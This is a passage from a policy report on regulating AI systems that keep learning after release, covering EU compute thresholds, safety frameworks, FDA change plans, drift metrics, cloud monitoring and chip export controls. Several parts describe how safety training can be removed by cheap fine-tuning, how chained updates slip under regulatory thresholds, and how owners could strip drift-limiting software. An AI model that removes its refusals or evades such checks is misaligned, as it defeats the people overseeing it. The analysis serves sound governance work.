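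The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It left the exemption for learning systems unchanged. Most high-risk systems on the market before those dates will come under the rules only if their designs change significantly afterwards, so their owners have a reason to avoid redesigning them.

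These rules don't fit a general-purpose assistant very well. Nobody has done a conformity assessment of the assistant, so there is no list of foreseen changes to compare its actual changes with. The shared learner and the local learner would come under these rules only if someone used them for a high-risk purpose.

### One third of the original compute

The AI Act doesn't specify when a modified general-purpose model becomes a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which aren't binding on companies, the answer depends mainly on who makes the change.

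The Commission regards a model as the same model if its original provider keeps developing it. The shared learner could therefore change every night for ten years without becoming a new model under EU law. This loophole is limited because the provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing those risks for as long as the model exists.

Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is:

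compute used for the modification > original training compute ÷ 3

A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold as its cutoff, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. If its modification of a systemic-risk model exceeds the cutoff, the company must notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce the risks. For other models, its documentation only has to cover the modification.

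The rule uses a fraction because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. For a model of a given size, a third of the original compute covers roughly a third as much data as the original training did. The Commission expects that much new training to change a model significantly, which seems reasonable, but much less training can also do so.

A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk and would cost around $18 million at the chip prices used earlier. One pass through the ten adversarial examples that can undo a model's safety training, at 1,000 tokens each, would take only 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP, or about a minute on one chip. Adding skills takes more compute than removing refusals, but it can still take far less than a third of the original training compute, as it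 probably did for OpenAI's o1.

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The criterion protects small companies from heavy duties, but it is a poor safety trigger. In principle, the Commission could still act on a dangerous modification that took little compute, because the guidelines call the one-third figure only "indicative". The Commission's *General FAQ*, however, presents that figure as the condition itself.

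With the efficient system, the same one-third threshold would affect far more companies. A third of 10^23 FLOP costs roughly $50,000, so a small firm could become a provider through an ordinary amount of extra training. But a company that spent $10 million modifying a model like Llama 3.1 405B would stay below the threshold.

### Ten small updates

Suppose a company makes ten updates to someone else's model, each using 5% of the original training compute. Each update is far below the one-third threshold, but the running total passes it at the seventh update and reaches 50% by the tenth. The guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification" and give no rule for adding up a series of updates.

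The Commission could treat the ten updates as one modification, especially if the company had planned them together. That would be harder if ten companies made one update each and passed the model along. The answer would then depend on what counts as the original model. If each company compared its own update with all the compute used before it, the tenth would calculate:

0.05 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 3.4%

Much larger changes could escape in the same way. If ten companies in a row each added just under a third of all the compute used so far, they would multiply the total by:

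(4/3)^10 ≈ 18

None of them would have become a provider.

Regulators could prevent this by measuring from the last full assessment. They would add up all the training compute used since then, compare it with the compute used to train the assessed version, and restart the count after the next full assessment. The EU already requires something similar for a different purpose. A provider whose model is below the systemic-risk threshold must track the model's total compute throughout its life, in case it crosses the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends counting by default all computation that directly updates a deployed model's weights. In a chain of ten companies, though, the last may not know how much training the first nine did.

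A running total can also overstate how much a model has changed. If ten updates each move its behaviour a distance d in the same direction, the behaviour ends up 10d from where it started. If the directions are random, the typical distance is √10 × d, or about 3.2d, for the same compute. The total is still useful as a reason to run tests, which can show what has changed.

Even a perfect running total would be useless for a system that learns locally. Suppose each owner's copy is the size of Llama 3.1 405B and learns from 10 million tokens a day. The threshold is a third of the original 15.6 trillion training tokens, or 5.2 trillion, so a copy would take about 1,400 years to reach it.

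### Time limits and company judgement

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models relies less on compute. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out two levels of testing for models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the code run the lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They choose these points and must justify them. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training compute, a wider group of users, more inference compute or access to a new tool.

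The company must complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model, and again if it has good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also update its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed. It reviews its whole safety framework every twelve months, or sooner if a model has developed materially different capabilities or tendencies.

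These triggers suit a learning system much better than a rule about new versions, because they work even if the company never announces one. But they depend heavily on the company's judgement. If the shared learner changes a little each night, the company could truthfully report every morning that nothing material had changed since the day before. The code would work better if companies also had to compare the current model with the last one they had fully assessed.

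California's Senate Bill 53 leaves even more to the companies. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but the law doesn't define the phrase. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Ziosi and colleagues think the amount of detail in these frameworks is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. If the criterion is vague, the shared learner's developer could go indefinitely without publishing a new report.

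The frameworks used to contain more numbers. Several early versions used "effective compute", which counts improvements in algorithms as extra training compute.

| Company | Early trigger for new tests | Later approach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months (2023) | Risk reports every three to six months (2026) |
| OpenAI | More than a twofold increase in effective compute (2023) | New frontier models, unexpectedly large gains from smaller updates, and significant changes in how a model is deployed (2025) |
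| Google DeepMind | Sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance (2025) |

Anthropic had already relaxed its interval in 2024, when it changed three months to six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods.

An effective-compute trigger has an advantage over a plain compute threshold because it works even if a company never enlarges its training runs. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a company using constant compute would reach OpenAI's old trigger in less than five months, Anthropic's in about nine and Google DeepMind's in twelve. But nobody knows the yearly rate precisely. With Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 times a year, Anthropic's fourfold increase could take anywhere from four months to two years. The newer wording avoids that calculation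 and can cover changes unrelated to compute, such as letting customers fine-tune a model. But it is harder for an outsider to check than a three-month deadline, because people can disagree about whether a change is "material".

Tests at fixed intervals can also be too slow for the pace of ordinary releases. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports that AI models had a half-life of six weeks in data from Vercel, a cloud platform for software developers. Most of the AI traffic ran on models less than two months old. If a model loses half its remaining use every six weeks, only about 5% is left after six months, so a six-monthly test of a frozen model would come after most of its users had left.

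For frozen models, the most important tests are usually those before each release, but frequent releases make it tempting to call a new model an update. Erben and colleagues warn that frequent updates, particularly to OpenAI's models, make it increasingly difficult to distinguish new models from modified ones. Testing at fixed intervals would matter much more for a system that keeps learning under one name.

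### Plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most developed system for software that changes after approval. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a significant change to a device. In December 2022 Congress confirmed that the FDA could instead approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

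Under the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for making them, which covers the data it will use, how it will retrain the software, the tests each new version must pass and how it will release the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

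An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software gives people without specialist training instructions for moving the probe as they take ultrasound images of the heart. In one study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it on 240 patients, and experts judged 237 of the scans good enough to assess the size of the left ventricle. A manufacturer planning to retrain software like this could promise to repeat such a test and release the new version only if it performed at least as well as the old one.

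Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices authorised by the FDA are "locked", meaning that the same input always gives the same result until the manufacturer releases an update. The FDA's public list of these devices had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025, but it doesn't record which ones keep learning while in use. Change control plans have mostly made it easier to release new locked versions, so they provide little direct evidence about continual learning.

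Caption Guidance takes in ultrasound images and gives instructions for using the probe. Experts largely agree on what a good scan looks like, and retraining the software on more heart scans won't teach it unrelated skills such as writing malware. Nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose assistant might change. A plan that allowed it to "become more helpful to users" would permit almost any change, including one that gradually made it refuse fewer requests.

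A plan for a general system would need to set limits on test results instead of listing changes. For example, the shared learner's company could commit to releasing a nightly update only if the model still refused at least 99% of a set of dangerous requests and scored below agreed levels on tests of hacking and biology. If an update failed, customers would keep the previous version. Cursor already tests each update to its coding model in roughly this way, but no outside body has approved its tests or limits. The main things to borrow from the FDA would be that outside approval and a requirement that companies apply again before loosening a limit.

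This would control only the dangers that someone had thought to test for, and attackers could still look for gaps. But it would be stricter than the EU's exemption for learning systems, under which many providers approve their own plans.

### Measuring drift

A regulator could also require new tests when a system's behaviour has moved too far from that of the tested version. In an article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez proposes "drift bounds" of this kind, along with logs of what the system has learned and a separation between its stable parts and those that learn. Barez acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

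Setting a drift bound requires choosing what to measure. The distance between the old and new weights is easy to calculate but a poor guide, because a small change in the weights can remove refusals while a larger one may be harmless. Comparing behaviour is more promising. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) considers how the EU might do this. It compares either the models' overall capability profiles or their answers to individual questions, with compute and data as possible substitutes.

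Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that don't show up in overall scores. Suppose two versions of a model both score 80% on a test of 1,000 questions. Each gets 200 wrong, and if no question is missed by both, there are 400 questions that only one version answers correctly.

A common measure of the difference between two models' answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

drift = average over all prompts of Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

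Here p is the probability the tested version gave each possible answer, and q is the probability the current version gives it. If the two versions are identical, the drift is zero.

A single average of drift across all prompts can be very misleading. Suppose the tested model opened 10% of its answers with a greeting and the current one does so in 50%. Measured only by whether an answer opens with a greeting, the drift is about 0.37. Suppose also that the model's refusal rate for bomb-making requests has fallen from 99% to 50%, and that such requests make up 1 in 10,000 prompts. That adds only about 0.00006 to the average, so the harmless change counts nearly 6,000 times as much as the dangerous one.

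Regulators could set separate, stricter limits for dangerous subjects, which would solve the problem for subjects they already know about. As with compute, they would also need to measure drift from the last fully tested version, not from the previous night's version.

Barez also suggests checking the model's internal features after every update. If researchers had identified, for example, the 50 features responsible for refusals, they could perhaps find damage to them before it showed up in the model's answers. But current methods for interpreting neural networks mostly describe a fixed network, and researchers have no mature way to follow a network's features through millions of updates.

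Update logs would be easier to introduce. If the shared model learns from 10 billion tokens a day, the text takes up about 40 gigabytes, and a nightly copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up another 810 gigabytes. A large company could afford to store both. After an accident, investigators could find the first version that behaved badly and examine the text it had learned from the day before.

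Logs are much less useful for preventing an accident. One person would need more than 50 years of reading around the clock to read a single day's text, and harmful learning can come from thousands of conversations that each look harmless. The logs would also contain users' private information. The local learner's logs would be on the owners' machines, and a hospital would have good reasons not to hand over its patients' records.

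Mistakes could be easier to reverse if a developer froze the original weights and trained only a small additional set. If something went wrong, the developer could remove the added weights and return to the version it had tested. While the added weights are in place, however, the system's behaviour depends on both sets, so freezing the original weights doesn't keep the whole system safe. Shao and colleagues' coding agent became much less likely to refuse harmful requests after reading its own notes, even though its weights never changed.

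The company that runs the shared learner could combine these measures, since it has every version and can withhold an update until the tests are finished. Regulators would mainly need access to the results and the power to check them. For the local learner, the developer could ship software that measures drift and stops the copy from learning once drift reaches a set limit, but an owner who controls the hardware could remove that software.

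## Access control through providers and cloud companies

A company that hosts its own model can control who uses it and for what. Companies that rent out computing power can apply some of the same controls to customers who bring their own models.

### From the account to the answer

A user of a hosted model normally starts by opening an account. A business building on the model uses an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send requests directly. Each request includes a secret key that links it to a paying customer. The provider can ask for more proof of identity, such as a passport or a company's registration, before it allows riskier uses.

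The request then passes through filters. A typical filter is a smaller model the provider has trained to recognise one kind of dangerous content, such as questions about making a pathogen more infectious. It can block the request, stop an answer halfway through, or flag the conversation for human review. The provider has to decide how strict to make the filter, since a stricter one stops more misuse but also blocks more legitimate requests from people such as virologists.

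Providers usually keep logs of conversations for a while, which lets them find patterns that no single request reveals. For example, they can notice that a user asked the same question about the login pages of 300 companies in one afternoon. Some business customers negotiate contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations, so the provider can rely only on real-time filters to catch misuse.

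Filters can't distinguish a security researcher from a criminal who asks the same question. A provider can partly solve this by creating tiers of trusted users. Most people get a cautious version of the model, while customers who have proved who they are and what they work on get fewer refusals. A provider can also limit access to a whole model to selected customers. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it offered API access only to selected partners in a private preview. Fortune (2026) described this as more proprietary than its rivals' paid models.

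Finally, the provider can withdraw access. When Anthropic discovered in autumn 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored attackers were using Claude Code, it investigated for about ten days and closed their accounts as it found them. By then the attackers had already broken into a few of their targets. Such delays are common when customers can sign up in minutes and investigations take days.

### Checking who rents the chips

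Someone who has a copy of a model's weights doesn't need the developer's servers, but still needs computers to run the model on. Many people rent these computers from a cloud company, which is called infrastructure as a service. Governments have therefore considered "know-your-customer" rules for cloud companies, like the rules that require banks to check who is opening an account.

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, because foreign hackers were using their services. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI added the concern that foreign customers could train dangerous models. The department responded to both orders with a proposed rule in January 2024.

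Under the proposal, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* explains that each American provider would have needed a written programme for identifying customers, suited to its risks. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), the Secretary of Commerce could have granted exemptions or restricted customers from particular countries.

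Cloud companies would also have had to report any foreign customer's transaction that could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. This duty would have applied only if the company had "knowledge" of the transaction, but a company couldn't have avoided it by deliberately not looking. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* says "knowledge" included awareness that such a transaction was highly probable.

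AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still lists the proposal as not enacted. The reports on AI training lost their basis when Trump revoked Biden's order, but the identity checks rest on an order Trump issued in 2021. Even without the revocation, the identity checks would have been more durable, because they would apply to any foreign customer, however little computing power the customer rented. The reports depended on the cloud company recognising a large training run.

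A narrower rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, took effect on November 19, 2026. Since 2009 the bureau had held that providing computing power over the internet is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a third country even if shipping those chips to the company would have required a licence.

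The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide a lot of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must check who owns and controls their customers. The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops.

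The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Data centres that operate as a single unit are counted together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Those that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

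This number suits current training methods. At the speed used for earlier estimates, 760 H100s would need about four years to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B, but they could train the efficient system in four days. The rule also applies only to companies from particular countries, so it gives a data centre no reason to look closely at a customer from France or Brazil.

The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, responds to the concern that foreign adversaries can rent chips from US cloud companies. The bill would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but would not require them to, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

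### What a gatekeeper can see

Access control prevents serious misuse only if three things are true:

- People can reach a sufficiently capable model only through a company that controls access to it.
- That company can see enough of what they are doing to judge whether it is dangerous.
- Dangerous uses need more computing power than a private person owns, so anyone with their own copy of a model still has to rent.

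How much anyone can see depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who can read requests and answers | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer | The developer |
| Another company's hosting service | The hosting company | The hosting company |
| Chips the user rents | Normally only the user | The cloud company |
| The user's own computers | Only the user | Nobody |

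A cloud company that rents out bare chips knows who pays the bill, how many chips they use and for how long, but it usually doesn't know whether the customer is designing a drug or a pathogen. Even a developer that can read every request and response may lack context, for example when an app company sends it requests from a million people through a single account.

### Muse Spark Open

On October 15, 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two Apple M5 Ultra Mac Studio desktop computers. Meta built it for programming and long agentic tasks. Meta's own tests included fixing bugs in a real iPhone app and adding features to it, with the model running entirely on the desktop computers.

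Each Mac Studio can have up to 512 gigabytes of memory that its graphics processor can use, so two can have about a terabyte. At two bytes per weight, the model would take up 1,632 gigabytes and wouldn't fit. At one byte per weight, it takes up 816 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the conversation. Storing weights less precisely usually makes the model's output slightly worse.

Memory decides whether a model can run at all, and the speed at which the chip reads that memory largely decides how fast it answers. Muse Spark Open is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 42 billion of its parameters for each token. At one byte each, the machine has to read 42 gigabytes per token, and the M5 Ultra reads 1.2 terabytes per second:

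1,200 ÷ 42 ≈ 29 tokens per second

This is a rough limit for two machines that take turns. If the model used all 816 billion parameters for every token, the same calculation would give about 1.5 tokens per second, too slow for most purposes. For comparison, Apple reports more than 36 tokens per second on four Macs, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026).

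The hardware is expensive for a household but cheap for a business. *Apple introduces new Mac Studio with M5 Max and M5 Ultra* (Evans, 2026) lists the M5 Ultra model from $5,499, which doesn't include the full memory. *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* (Dent, 2026) lists the machine under review at $11,299, when buyers could get at most 256 gigabytes. Two machines with 512 gigabytes each therefore probably cost well over $20,000, which a small company, a criminal group or a keen hobbyist could afford.

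Meta gave the model extra safety training because it was publishing the weights, and says the model met the release thresholds in its own safety framework. That framework covers the most severe risks, so the release is some evidence that Meta doesn't think this model could cause a catastrophe. But the safety training is in the weights, which owners can change. Meta encourages owners to adapt the model, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes software for further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning experiments showed that even training on harmless data can weaken refusals.

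Some access control remains for this model. Several companies host it, and many customers will pay for a hosted version because it is faster and easier. These companies can stop a careless or impulsive person by filtering requests and closing accounts, but anyone with a strong reason to avoid those controls can download the weights.

### How long the lead lasts

Three days before publishing Muse Spark Open, Meta released a more capable model, Muse Wonder, which Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, calls Meta's first model at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta intends to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Providers therefore still control access to the most capable systems, and the importance of that control depends on how long it takes for similar capability to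 become available without it.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single gaming graphics card were six to twelve months behind the frontier. In October 2025 it put the average lag for open-weight models of any size at about three months. Both estimates are more than a year old, and both rely on benchmarks, where smaller models often do better than they do in real work. More recently, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 just over six months after a private preview of the first version.

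Users can close some of the remaining gap by giving a weaker model more time to think. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They point out that someone who wants to misuse AI may then not need to get past a proprietary model's safeguards, because an open-weight model is good enough.

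A lead of six months to a year is still valuable, because software companies can use a hosted model to find and repair flaws before everyone has a model that can exploit them. That lead helps much less against a pathogen, since developing and distributing a vaccine can take longer. Access control also works best when tests have already shown the developer which capabilities need the extra time.

### The case for data centres

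The strongest reason to expect access control to keep working is that the most demanding uses of AI take a lot of inference. At 29 tokens per second, a pair of Mac Studios produces about 2.5 million tokens a day. If a group wanted to search a large body of software for flaws, using 1,000 attempts of a million tokens each, the two machines would need more than a year. A data centre could run the attempts in parallel and finish the same day.

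If frontier performance increasingly depends on heavy inference, owning the weights will matter less than having enough chips, and most people with enough chips will be renting them. For this reason, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects open-weight models to become somewhat less important, though he adds that heavy inference could increase the risk of misuse on a few narrow tasks.

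The argument is weakest for narrow tasks. Someone who needs a model for one dangerous project doesn't have to serve millions of customers or search all the world's software. A hundred attempts at one difficult question, at 10,000 tokens each, come to a million tokens, which the two Macs could produce in about ten hours. Local machines are also improving. Apple says the M5 Ultra's peak performance on AI tasks is up to 4.3 times that of the M3 Ultra.

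The shared learner would give its provider more control over users. Everything it had learned since release would be stored in weights on the provider's servers. An open-weight rival might match it on the day of release, but a year later would lack the experience it had gained from millions of users. A customer who lost access would lose that experience too, and couldn't replace it by buying hardware.

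Under the same design, the provider would also have to decide whose conversations the model learns from. Unlike a frozen model, the shared learner is taught by its users, and what one user teaches it can affect everyone the next morning. Goemans and colleagues warn that malicious users could push a learning system towards unsafe behaviour. The provider could respond by letting everyone use the model but training it only on conversations with customers whose identity it has checked. That would give trusted tiers a second purpose, but the model would learn from a smaller and less varied group of people.

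### Two systems without a gate

The efficient system removes the conditions that make access control work. Thousands of organisations could afford to train one. Each could set up accounts and filters, but a person whom one developer turns away could go to another. If every one of 1,000 developers had a 99% chance of running its controls well, the chance that all of them did would be:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

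The efficient system would probably also be small. A common rule of thumb for transformers is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting that into the formula for training compute, with N as the number of parameters, gives:

6 × N × 20N = 10^23

N ≈ 29 billion

At one byte per parameter, such a model takes up 29 gigabytes and fits on one top-end gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. A design other than the transformer might need more, since the brain has an estimated 100 trillion synapses. But if the rule holds even roughly, nobody would need a cloud company to run the system, and once one developer had published the weights, nobody else would need to train it.

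The cloud companies could notice it only during training, and a bill of about $150,000 for 100 chips is ordinary business for them. They could verify the customer's identity, as the 2024 proposal would have required for foreigners, but they would learn little from the name of someone with no history of wrongdoing.

With the local learner, the developer's control ends when it hands over a copy. Before that, it can check who the owner is and refuse to supply anyone it doesn't trust. Limiting sales to hospitals and large companies, for example, would be a real safeguard. Afterwards, the developer can't see requests, search logs or withdraw the copy by closing an account. The owner's copy may also become more capable than the one the developer agreed to supply, so a decision that was reasonable at the time may look reckless within a year.

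Muse Spark Open already has some of what a local learner needs, since owners can run it privately and train it further. But it doesn't learn automatically from use, and full training is still beyond a pair of desktop machines. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes of memory for each weight being trained, or about 13 terabytes for all of Muse Spark Open. An owner with one terabyte could train only a small set of additional weights. Anyone who wanted to change the whole model would probably rent chips, so the cloud company would still control access to the computing power needed for the largest changes.

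### What cloud companies could monitor

If developers can no longer see how people use their models, cloud companies might be able to watch for misuse instead. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways they could do this and find serious obstacles to each.

Cloud companies could check customers' identities. This would deter people who don't want a record of what they rented, and would give investigators somewhere to start after an attack. But the companies would have to collect and store personal information about customers who have done nothing suspicious, and critics of earlier proposals have argued that this conflicts with privacy law.

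Cloud companies could also examine content. When a cloud company hosts the model, automated software could scan requests and keep a log only when it finds strong signs of a particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Monitoring is much harder when a customer rents bare chips and runs a private model, because the company would have to inspect the customer's computations, which may include medical records or trade secrets. Confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, might one day let software check for misuse without revealing anything else to the cloud company. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on this scale would be legal or commercially viable even then.

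The least intrusive option is to look only at patterns of use. A cloud company already measures how much computing power each customer uses, and could investigate unusual peaks. This could work for misuse that needs a lot of inference, such as a large search for software flaws. But many legitimate customers have peaks too, and heavy inference is becoming normal. A small model answering a few dangerous questions wouldn't produce a peak.

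Goemans and colleagues think these methods are most promising in combination. A hypothetical example shows the weakness of relying on just one. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, ten of whom are misusing AI. If a content filter catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 legitimate customers, the company gets nine correct warnings and about 1,000 false ones.

Now suppose the company investigates only flagged customers whose usage has also jumped. Usage jumps for half of the misusers and 1% of everyone else. If the two signals are independent, this leaves about 10 false warnings and four or five correct ones. The company can investigate 15 customers properly, but it misses half of the misusers the filter found.

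The two signals wouldn't be independent. A security firm that tests its clients' software would trigger both, because it routinely writes about exploits and uses a lot of computing power. If the company had verified the firm's identity and line of work, it could set that warning aside without reading the firm's logs. The company might be justified in reading a small number of logs in the remaining cases.

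All of this would need cooperation between competing cloud companies, because otherwise a customer cut off by one could switch to another. Their contracts and privacy laws may stop them from sharing the necessary information. Goemans and colleagues say that nobody has studied in depth whether cloud monitoring is feasible. Even if it overcame these obstacles, it would cover only rented chips and would miss a model running on a desktop computer.

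## Chip export controls and the need for computing power

Export controls apply when a company tries to buy chips, which is earlier than cloud monitoring, which applies once someone has rented them. The United States uses these controls mainly to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can get for AI.

### How the controls work

Anyone sending a controlled chip to a restricted country needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS considers applications for some destinations on their merits, but for others it applies a "presumption of denial" and refuses nearly all of them. The rules also cover chips that never pass through the United States. TSMC, which manufactures most of the best AI chips at its plants in Taiwan, depends on American software and equipment, and the US government claims authority over what that equipment produces.

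The definition of a controlled chip has changed along with ideas about what AI developers need. The October 2022 rules covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips, because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and sold it legally in China until BIS tightened the rules a year later.

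Nvidia then designed the H20 for Chinese customers. It does about 15% as many operations per second as an H100, but it reads its memory slightly faster, at 4 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. That made it poor for training but very good for serving users, since memory speed largely determines how fast a model answers. Because the export rule limited arithmetic speed, it missed serving, one of the main uses of AI chips. The government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and started granting them a few months later.

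President Biden's administration tried to extend the controls to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) covered advanced chips and the weights of some closed models. Close allies would have had fairly easy access to chips. Most other countries would have had quotas, typically about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, and BIS would have denied nearly all exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Even some buyers in allied countries would have had to promise not to pass the chips on or rent them out elsewhere. According to JD Supra, BIS would have required that promise before any shipment with total processing performance above 253 million, about 16,000 H100s.

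The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework. It didn't formally withdraw most of the framework until November 2026, as Morrison Foerster explains.

In between, it relaxed the policy on sales to China. Under a rule that the Federal Register (2026) published on January 15, BIS considers applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, at about 15,800 and 4,800. The exporter must show that the sales won't delay American orders, and shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of that chip's shipments to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

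Half of American sales could still be a very large number of chips. A company with 100,000 H200s running at the speed used in earlier estimates could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. The rule also keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so a Chinese company may find it easier to get a licence for chips in Shanghai than for the same chips in Kuala Lumpur.

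The November 2026 rule is stricter. Besides controlling remote access, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter reports the sale.

### Few suppliers, many leaks

The controls are based on the theory that frontier progress needs large amounts of computing power, that the chips come from only a few suppliers, and that a rival without enough chips can't make up the shortfall with better methods.

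The point about suppliers is the least controversial. Nvidia and a handful of other companies design the best chips, TSMC makes most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns. Huawei and other Chinese companies also make AI chips, but without ASML's best machines they have struggled to match Nvidia in quality and quantity.

Having few suppliers doesn't guarantee control over where the chips end up. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is 750,000 to a million chips.

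Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so the gap suggests that a lot of equipment travels through other countries. Some of it is ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers from Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, prices they think only AI servers could explain. The total relies partly on private data, so outsiders can't check it.

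Chinese companies can also get computing power legally. Nanos and colleagues note that these companies can build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

The controls still have some effect despite leaks on this scale, because smuggled chips cost more and a company that buys them in small batches may have trouble assembling them into one large cluster. But the efficient system would need only about 100 chips for a month, or roughly one in every 10,000 of the restricted chips that may already be in China. No plausible improvement in customs enforcement would stop someone from getting so few.

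### Four uses of computing power

AI companies use chips to train models, run research experiments, serve users and, in a few cases, let a deployed model keep learning from its use. A chip shortage affects these activities differently, and a new kind of AI system could need much less compute for one and much more for another.

AI research needs a lot of chips, in addition to those used for the final training runs that get the most attention from regulators. To find out whether a new method works, a company trains many models that it never releases. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that money went to research and development, which includes training, and less than a third went to serving customers.

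A company with fewer chips has less computing power to divide between serving customers and doing research. Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting customers' demand used most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research on its next generation of models. Export controls may therefore slow Chinese research even if every company there still has enough chips for a large training run.

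Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this effect:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. If two companies have equal labour but one has an eighth of the other's research compute, it progresses about 2.5 times (8^0.45) more slowly. To keep up, it would need about 5.5 times as much labour. The exponents are assumptions, and the formula lets labour replace compute without limit, which can't be right because researchers with no chips couldn't test anything. Tadepalli concludes that research compute is a good target for regulation.

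The table applies the four uses to the three imagined systems.

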